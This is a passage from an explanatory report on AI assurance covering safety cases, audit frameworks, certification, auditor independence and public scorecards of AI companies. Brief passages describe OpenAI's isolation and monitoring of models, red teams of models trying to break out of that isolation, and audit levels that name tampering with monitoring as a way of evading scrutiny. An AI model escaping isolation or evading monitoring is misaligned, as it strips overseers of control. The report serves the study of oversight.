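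The account can be read as the outline of an assurance case. The claim is that OpenAI keeps the risk under control at each stage, and the strategy is to combine four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring it. The context changes with the stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think training a model to behave well is yet enough to prevent harm. After release, it relies more on the model's behaviour.

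OpenAI also searches for defeaters by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolation. A critic would ask whether the layers could fail together, since four layers that depend on one faulty component protect much less than four independent ones. Outsiders can only examine that question properly if they see the full argument and the test results. Under the September guidelines, OpenAI would publish the findings of its investigations into serious incidents, while the safety cases go to internal overseers and auditors. The public therefore gets a description of the safeguards but not the main benefit of an assurance case, the chance to challenge each step of the argument.

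### The principles these cases leave out

Most of the principles in the published guidelines play little part in these cases. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. These risks mainly concern non-maleficence. Manipulation also concerns autonomy, but it relates to only one of PRAISE's five conditions for autonomy, or perhaps two if manipulation includes deception.

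Justice is the largest omission. A developer can argue that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe without considering who benefits from it, who loses work because of it, or whether it treats men and women alike. The developer also does not have to show that the model benefits anyone. Privacy comes up mainly where a model might leak confidential information, and transparency mainly means that the developer's own staff can see what the model is doing. The people the model affects may still have no explanation of its decisions.

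This narrow scope has a reasonable defence. A catastrophe could affect everyone, and the developer of a general-purpose model can't know all the ways customers will use it. PRAISE itself requires a defined purpose and context, which the ranking firm has and OpenAI often lacks. Developers may also have policies on bias and privacy outside their safety cases.

But the division of labour only works if somebody takes on the rest. Suppose the ranking firm builds its next version on a frontier model and tells employers that the model has passed a rigorous safety review. The claim may be true, and it may reassure employers that the software won't help anyone make a weapon. The firm would still have to write its own argument that applicants can find out why the software ranked them below the cut.

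## Audit frameworks: who checks, what they see and what a certificate covers

The ranking firm writes its own assurance case, so it can leave out unfavourable facts. In an audit, someone who didn't build the system checks it. This makes such facts harder to leave out, but only if the auditor has access to the relevant evidence, and the company under audit often has a say in what the auditor can see.

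### Seven choices that can change the result

An audit has seven steps. The auditor and the client agree on what to examine (scope), what to measure it against (criteria) and what the auditor may see (access). The auditor then gathers evidence and reaches a finding. Afterwards, the client may or may not fix the problems (remedy), and someone decides who can read the report (publication).

Suppose the ranking firm's software treats applicants to law firms fairly but marks down people over 50 who apply to supermarkets. An auditor could miss this, or find it to no effect, because of a choice at any of the seven steps:

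| Step | A choice that hides the problem | A choice that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Examine the software as law firms use it | Include the supermarkets |
| Criteria | Check for bias by sex and race | Check for bias by age as well |
| Access | Read the firm's policies | Run test applications through the software |
| Evidence | Accept the firm's summary of its own tests | Repeat the tests with new applications |
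| Finding | Report the average gap across all employers | Report each type of employer separately |
| Remedy | Accept a promise to look into it | Set a deadline and test again |
| Publication | Send the report to the firm's managers only | Publish a summary that applicants can read |

Good choices at six steps can't make up for a bad one at the remaining step. For example, an auditor with full access to the model will still miss age bias if the criteria don't cover age. The bias audits that New York City requires for hiring tools don't cover it.

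An auditor who made every choice in the middle column could still write an accurate report. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in stricter rules for her competitors, but it is still sound advice to read a report's scope before its finding.

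*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers that give evaluators inside information typically negotiate a separate contract with each one, on terms the public rarely sees, and can affect the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something suspicious. They also want auditors to hold an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors can.

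It also matters who the auditor is. The AI Now Institute distinguishes between first-party audits by a company's own teams, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by outsiders who don't work for the company. Many people in the industry use "third-party" more loosely, for any outside auditor, including one the company chose and paid.

### SMACTR: an audit before launch

The cheapest time to find the supermarket problem is before any supermarket has bought the software. The internal audit that *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* proposes runs alongside development and is called SMACTR, after its five stages:

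1. Scoping. The auditors study what the product is for and which principles apply, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They barely touch the system.
2. Mapping. They record who is working on the product, interview the engineers, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing the ways a design could fail.
3. Artifact collection. They check that the documents exist, including a datasheet for the data and a "model card", which describes how the model was built and how well it performs for different groups.
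4. Testing. They feed the system inputs chosen to make it fail, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and write a report. A "design history file" keeps the documents together so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions.

Raji and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary clients of a consultancy. One wants a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The mapping stage shows that the booth would work badly for some autistic people and for customers from cultures where people don't smile for photographs. According to the datasheet, about 78% of the people in the training images are 45 or younger. The auditors could recommend more varied training data and a booth that uses smile detection only if the customer switches it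 on.

The other client wants software to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could end in a child's death. The audit might lead the consultancy to cancel the project, which an auditor who arrives after launch can seldom achieve.

Internal auditors can also see training data and early versions of a model, which companies often keep from outsiders as trade secrets. Before the ranking firm trained a model, its internal auditors could find out that all the data came from one employer's past hires.

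The main weakness of internal auditors is that they work for the company. Raji and colleagues accept that these auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and regard internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks. A smaller problem is that auditors may write missing documents themselves at the third stage, and so end up assessing their own work. SMACTR also does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Both clients are imaginary, so the examples explain the procedure but do not show that it works.

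### Fourteen weeks at AstraZeneca

Ethics-based auditing means checking an organisation's conduct against moral principles, including ones that go beyond the law. Researchers have rarely observed such audits directly. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through one. They sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

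AstraZeneca published five principles for data and AI in November 2020, including commitments that its systems would be fair, explainable and transparent. In the last quarter of 2021, it hired a large professional services firm, unnamed in the study, to check how far the company had adopted them. The auditors reviewed the company's overall procedures, then examined selected projects more closely. AI Now would presumably call this a second-party audit.

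The auditors read documents and asked managers and developers open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system is fair. They did not review source code, datasets or model outputs. Some employees found this odd, and one said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

Mökander and Floridi defend the approach, arguing that companies will agree to it more readily because they can keep their code and data private, and that better procedures should improve future systems as well as present ones. But they accept that an audit with no technical part can't verify what AI systems do to people over time. Outsiders who test a finished product see its output but not the records behind it. Raji and colleagues mention one such test, which found that facial analysis software had much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Auditors who only read the developers'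 policies could easily have missed this difference.

AstraZeneca's first difficulty was deciding what counted as AI. One manager insisted that their team had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with long-established statistical methods. The company gave up on a precise definition and listed examples instead. An ordinary statistical test was out of scope, but an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial was included.

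This was sensible, but it left the company without a complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to suggest projects for closer review. A department could have kept quiet about a troubled project, though nothing in the study suggests that any did.

Suppliers were another gap. When the auditors asked about the training data for one system, an employee said that an outside partner held the data and that requests to see it had failed. Mökander and Floridi warn that a company may outsource its most sensitive projects if bought-in systems face weaker requirements. An employer who buys the ranking firm's software is in AstraZeneca's position, and would need a purchase contract that gives it the right to inspect the data.

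The remaining difficulties are common in large companies. Research staff thought of risk mainly as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. AstraZeneca took more than six months to write its principles and another year to spread them through the business. Some employees still hadn't heard of the compliance document when the auditors arrived.

The audit was fairly light, but it still took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for one person. Four full-time staff also coordinated AI governance during 2020 and 2021. A company with 76,000 employees can spare that much staff time, but the ranking firm might struggle to.

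The clearest benefit came before the auditors had found anything, when managers who knew that an audit was coming talked to their teams about the principles and set up procedures to show that they followed them. One employee worried that the team was thinking too much about the audit and not enough about doing the right thing. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which he and Floridi disclose, but they report enough unflattering details to be credible. Their study is evidence of how hard such an audit is, but it provides hardly any evidence of whether the audit works, because they didn't try to measure whether AstraZeneca's AI systems behaved any better afterwards.

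### capAI: from design to retirement

In 2022, Floridi, Mökander and others at Oxford and Bologna published capAI, a more detailed procedure designed to help companies prepare for the EU's AI Act, which was then still a draft. It covers five stages in a system's life: design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. Including retirement is useful because a system can still cause problems after it is withdrawn. The ranking firm, for instance, would have to decide what happens to old applicants' data when it replaces version 4.

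The procedure produces three documents. An internal review protocol records the checks at each stage and stays within the company. A summary datasheet contains the information the company must enter in the EU's public database of high-risk systems. An external scorecard describes the system's purpose, values, data and governance for customers and others.

capAI handles publication better than SMACTR does, because the company plans from the start what outsiders will see. But the company can fill in all three documents itself, and a reader of the scorecard can't compare it with the confidential protocol. Companies would also have to check capAI against the final Act, which differs from the draft.

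### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation develops or uses AI. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published it in December 2023. An organisation that follows it must have an AI policy, assess risks and decide how to treat them, assess how its systems could affect people and society, audit itself and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and information for users. The organisation states which it applies and justifies leaving out the rest.

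Certification bodies, not ISO, certify organisations. Their auditors first check that the organisation's documents are ready, then use interviews and samples of records to check that staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year in between.

Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra rules for certifiers of AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. The general rules for certifiers forbid them from selling advice to a client on the management system they certify.

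The certificate's scope statement names the activities covered and sometimes the products or sites. If a model falls within that scope, the certificate shows only that the organisation has procedures that should apply to it. The certifier doesn't have to test the model, and the standard sets no pass mark for accuracy or bias. The ranking firm could discover that its software marks down older applicants, record the risk, put a manager in charge of it and have its directors accept it for stated reasons. An auditor might challenge those reasons, but couldn't cite a maximum gap between older and younger applicants, because the standard doesn't set one.

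A management-system certificate also remains valid after changes that would make a product certificate out of date. If the firm retrains its model in April under the same procedures, its certificate from March still applies, and an employer could easily misread it as approval of the new model. To prevent this, the rules for certifiers prohibit clients from using the certification mark in a way that suggests a product has passed.

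Several AI developers hold certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for services including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. Anthropic announced one in January 2025, issued by Desai's company, Schellman. Google and Microsoft have obtained certificates for some of their AI services. Anthropic's certificate is reasonable evidence that an outsider examined how the company organises its work on AI. A customer who wants to know whether a particular Claude model is safe would need test results and the argument built on them.

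The four designs leave outsiders with very different things to read:

| Design | Who checks | What they examine | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMACTR | The company's own auditors | Documents, data and the system itself | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
| AstraZeneca's ethics-based audit | A hired firm | Procedures, documents and people's answers | A case study by two researchers |
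| capAI | Usually the company | Each stage of the system's life | A datasheet and a scorecard |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited certifier | The management system | A certificate and its scope |

The ISO certificate's checkers are the most independent, but SMACTR's auditors are the most likely to find the supermarket problem because they test the software. The ranking firm could reasonably use both, with the certifier checking the SMACTR procedure.

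### When a certificate helps a buyer

The main economic argument for certification concerns information asymmetry. The ranking firm knows how carefully it tested its software, but an employer can't easily tell it apart from a careless firm that makes the same claims. Employers then have no reason to pay more for care, and the careful firm bears a cost that its competitor avoids. Peter Cihon and colleagues argued in 2021 that certification can reduce this asymmetry and give companies a reason to adopt ethical principles. Brundage and colleagues make a similar argument about the largest AI developers, and add that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models.

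Cihon and colleagues also described two ways that certification fails. A company may display the certificate without changing what it does, or it may meet every requirement and still not achieve the goal because the requirements were wrong. Independent auditors can help with the first failure but can do little about the second, since their job is to apply the requirements.

The argument also requires that the certificate be harder for a careless firm to get than for a careful one. If both can buy the same template documents, the employer learns from the certificate only that a firm paid for it. Cihon and colleagues recommended that schemes emphasise things that stay valuable as technology changes, such as ethics training for developers. That keeps a scheme up to date, but a careless firm can send its developers on a course as easily as a careful one. A test of the software would separate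 the two firms better, although someone would have to keep revising it.

The argument also holds mainly for people who can choose a different product. Employers can buy certified software, but applicants have no say in which software ranks their applications. If employers care more about speed than about fairness to older applicants, a certificate could give them complete information without changing anything for the applicants.

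### The NIST framework and the EU's AI Act

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions: "govern" (policies and responsibilities), "map" (the setting and its risks), "measure" (testing) and "manage" (responding to the risks). It is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificates for it. Under one item, organisations should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. An auditor could use this as a criterion, but the framework, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable.

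The EU's AI Act is binding, and it requires providers to carry out a conformity assessment before selling high-risk software in the EU. This assessment checks that the product meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Providers of hiring software do the assessment themselves, so the ranking firm would review its own quality management system and technical documents, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on its product. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, are involved for some other systems, including certain biometric ones. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, so the Act is stricter about retraining than ISO/IEC 42001.

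Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU officially lists a standard, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have this status, so the firm couldn't rely on its certificate to show that its product complies.

The standards have run late. The Act's duties for hiring software were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus.

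Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets them show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. It commits developers to bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The exception for failed searches may be realistic while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it also gives developers less reason to help train more of them.

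### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor that depends on one client for much of its income has a reason to be lenient, and Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings. They say that payment should never depend on the audit's result, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may still hope to be rehired.

Other professions limit how much income an auditor may get from a single client, typically to 10% or 15% of annual fees. This limit would be hard to apply to auditors of the largest AI developers because there are so few of those developers. An audit firm whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each, which is over both limits, so it would need other kinds of client as well. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that the threshold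 may have to be higher.

They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, public disclosure of financial ties, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit. They propose an oversight body for auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron, with the power to inspect audits and withdraw credentials. Most of these rules are standard in finance, where they have not eliminated conflicts of interest.

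A more thorough solution would stop the company from choosing its auditor. For hiring software, employers could pay into a common fund that assigns an auditor to each product at random, so the auditor would gain nothing by pleasing the ranking firm. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research on payment models that don't depend on the audited company, with progress by the end of 2026. Their scheme requires payment from another source only at the upper levels of assurance.

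### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* comes from AVERI, a nonprofit institute that campaigns for outside audits of the leading AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The paper's main proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how far to rely on an audit.

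| Level | What the auditors get | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system, some internal information, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of deeper access, safety cases, decision records, staff from several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
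| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to every model, with authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous monitoring, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

A level describes how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examine is the one that customers use. Audits seriously address the possibility that the company is lying only from AAL-3 upwards.

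Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as one of the first AAL-1 audits. They thought AAL-2 could be feasible by mid-2026 and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027, if companies and funders invested enough.

The scale would make reports easier to interpret. AstraZeneca's auditors had less access to the AI systems than even AAL-1 requires, and stating the level would have made that clear to readers. But the costs are loose estimates, and nobody has yet shown that an AAL-2 audit finds more than an AAL-1 audit of the same company. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from the proposal.

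The paper also asks auditors to look at the whole company, with good reason. An auditor who tests only the public version of a model will learn nothing about a more capable version that employees already use, or about how easily someone could steal it. But like the developers' safety cases, the proposed audits leave out most of the ethical principles. They cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

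Audits of fast-changing systems also go out of date quickly. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusion should lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true, for example when the developer relaxes a safety filter. Auditors could review companies' procedures thoroughly once or twice a year, while software monitors the model's behaviour continuously. According to Desai, a joint scheme from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC takes a simpler approach and retests AI agents every quarter.

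Assessors' access is already disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of assessors for its November pilot but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The difference could determine what the assessors find, because an employee can come across a worrying message by accident, while an assessor with a list of permitted documents has to know what to ask for.

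### Auditors by 31 December

American politicians have begun to ask for outside audits too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026) that includes independent audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. No date is set for finishing the audits.

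These deadlines let a company hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will apply, which the company writes itself. If the auditor helps write them, it will later be judging its own work, a conflict that Desai warns about. She also points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires. One company could therefore keep the promise with a three-week test of a single model, and another with a year-long investigation of the whole company.

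California gives public authorities a larger role. Under SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can verify the companies' claims (GovAI, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). The companies still choose most of the criteria, but not who checks them. A draft federal bill from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a section on independent verification. If Congress took up the bill, it could settle the questions that the accord leaves to each company, including who may call themselves an auditor.

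## Public scorecards of AI companies

Several groups score AI companies on what they publish and on how they answer questions, because most researchers, journalists and customers can't ask a company for unpublished documents as an auditor can. The ranking firm is too small to appear on these scorecards, but it could use them to compare suppliers if it builds its next version on a large company's model.

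The scorers search for evidence on each indicator and usually give a failing mark if the company has disclosed nothing about it, so a company that does something well without mentioning it gets the same mark as one that doesn't do it at all.

### Stanford's 100 questions about transparency

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that other products build on. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), defines an index as a measure of a complex idea that combines many simple indicators. For the third and latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which follow a model from its raw materials to its users:

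| Part | Indicators | Example | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (what went into the model) | 34 | What are the five largest sources of licensed training data? | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | Did the developer test the model's risks before release and publish the results with it? | 13.8 |
| Downstream (how people use it) | 36 | Does the developer run a public bug bounty that covers the model? | 17.8 |

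Each indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit, and comes with a definition, notes on what counts and an example of a sufficient answer. One indicator covers bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI got the point for describing its programme in detail. Anthropic also has a programme but didn't get the point because it left out key terms.

Each disclosure earns one point, however much it reveals. All 13 companies earned a point for publishing a log of changes to their model. Only IBM earned the point for naming its sources of licensed data, which is much more revealing. A developer can also earn some points without providing the information requested. If it trains its model on rented computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know. This is fair to the developer, but the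 reader still doesn't learn how much energy the training took.

### How companies can answer the scorers

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to each prepare a report covering all 100 indicators, and seven did. The researchers prepared reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two scorers then judged each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

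Each company received its draft scores and had a week to begin responding. Some exchanged many emails with the researchers or met them online. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points, though AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. A company can reveal facts that no outsider could find, so some of this gap reflects who wrote the report. But the seven also did better on six items that are public by nature, such as whether anyone can download the model, so they were probably more open to begin with.

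Outside researchers also miss information. Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to search the same sources for the six companies that hadn't written reports. On average, it found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. The final reports combined both sets of findings, but a gap of a few points between two companies still means little.

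Of the ten companies that did not take part, one said its staff were too busy. Another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. That is hard to accept, because the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses.

Companies that engaged raised more serious objections. Google argued that publishing how much computing power it used could let competitors work out its methods and attackers find weaknesses. It also worried that details of its training data could help someone tamper with the data. Anthropic replied that the information for 27 indicators was proprietary.

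These reasons are plausible for computing power and data, but they don't explain why Google doesn't name the outside organisations it hires to assess its models' risks, when Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI name theirs. IBM's 95 points show that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but IBM puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million. A company that has spent far more on a leading model has more to lose by explaining how it built that model.

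### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. These figures are not directly comparable because the criteria changed, which Stanford University (2025) asked readers to keep in mind. On their own, they do not show that AI companies became more open and then less open.

Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and revised the other 36, often making them stricter. For example, a developer could previously earn a point for a vague account of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically worked on after the model's initial training. The researchers also added companies they had not scored before, and fewer companies wrote their own reports.

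The earlier rise has a similar problem, because it came partly from a new procedure. In 2024, companies submitted their own reports for the first time, and on average each disclosed new information on about 17 indicators. Readers did benefit from these disclosures.

Comparing the same companies across editions is more informative. Of the nine in both of the last two editions, seven scored lower in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. These changes still reflect differences in the questions as well as in the companies' behaviour.

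Individual answers are the best evidence that some companies became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed the equivalent fact in 2025. The averages can't show how much less open these companies became.

### Seven experts grade nine companies

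The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than transparency. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. It has 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Example | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Did outsiders test the model before release? | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
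| Current harms | 9 | How did the company respond to serious incidents? | B- (Anthropic) |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Do measurable limits trigger a response? | B- (Anthropic) |
| Existential safety | 4 | Does the company have a credible plan for controlling very capable AI? | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Can employees safely report concerns? | B (Anthropic) |
| Information sharing | 10 | Does the company publish the standing instructions it gives its model? | B+ (Anthropic) |

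The institute's staff collected company documents, news reports and results from outside safety tests. They also sent a survey to all nine companies, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the domains they knew about, weighting each indicator as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

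On the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0, the results were:

| Company | Score | Grade | Previous grade (winter 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

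The letters can exaggerate small differences. A C+ requires 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02.

Experts can consider things that a yes-or-no indicator would miss. Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable on paper, for example, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. But the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer chose a C or that some chose an A and others an F.

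Two of the ten indicators on information sharing are also questionable. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could be completely open about the risks and still oppose a ban.

Companies can supply evidence through the survey, but the institute's published method doesn't include a stage where they can contest a draft grade. Some companies publicly dispute the underlying facts. For example, the institute discusses, under current harms, American allegations that Alibaba and Z.ai support the Chinese military, which both companies deny. Chinese companies could also object that they follow government rules, whereas American ones make voluntary promises. The institute tried to allow for this by giving reviewers a summary of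 Chinese regulation for each domain.

### Rating the promises in safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading these frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, but did not grade any. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria.

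One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept. The scorers chose one of seven marks from 0% to 100% and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". They took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Every company did badly by those standards. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42, an Emirati company, with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, so the standards explain only part of the low scores, though a new industry might reasonably object to being compared with aviation.

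SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and they publish quotations and reasons for all 780 scores so that readers can check them. Some scores are open to dispute. Cohere scored no more than 10% for justifying its exclusions, although it explains in its framework that it leaves out nuclear risks and self-copying AI because research on them is immature.

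Ratings of companies' promises also go out of date when the promises change. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for replacing its commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment that depends on what competitors do. They also found weaker pause commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

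### Did companies keep their word to the White House?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and watermarks for AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

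OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%. The average was 53%, and Apple, which had signed most recently, scored 13%. Some of the commitments were so vague that the two scorers struggled to apply them. They initially agreed on only 76% of decisions, well below the agreement rate for Stanford's index.

Meta earned the point for the commitment to "protect children" by working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, including several that had nothing to watermark because they don't make audio or image generators.

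Wang and colleagues rejected some of the companies' claims. Meta believed it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing facts about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence that it shared more than it made public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. Both decisions seem fair. A better objection to the whole exercise is that only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept its word without publishing proof.

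Wang and colleagues' scorecard also gives two different averages for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), 17% and 23%. The likely cause is Palantir's score for this, which is zero in the text and full marks in a table. The difference changes Palantir's total from 37% to 47%, so readers should check the evidence before relying on one company's score.

### Why two indices rank the same companies differently

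The Stanford index of December 2025 and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which uses evidence up to 8 November, are close enough in date to compare. Seven companies appear in both, and the ranks below are among those seven only.

| Company | Transparency score | Rank | Safety grade | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | C+ | 1 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | C | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | C+ | 2 |
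| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | D | 6 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | D | 5 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | D- | 7 |
| xAI | 14 | 7 | D | 4 |

The same three companies lead the indices, though in different orders, and the results differ most for xAI and DeepSeek. Stanford gives DeepSeek points for letting anyone download its model and for disclosing what hardware it used and how long training took. DeepSeek has no safety framework, which lowers its score in the safety index. xAI has a framework and had answered the institute's survey, but it got none of Stanford's points on risks, safeguards built into the model or monitoring after release.

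Timing may also explain some of the difference. Stanford scored the models that companies considered their flagships in May 2025, while the institute looked at evidence from six months later. The two indexes also don't cover all the same companies. IBM, by far the most transparent company in Stanford's index, isn't in the safety index, which concentrates on developers of the most capable models.

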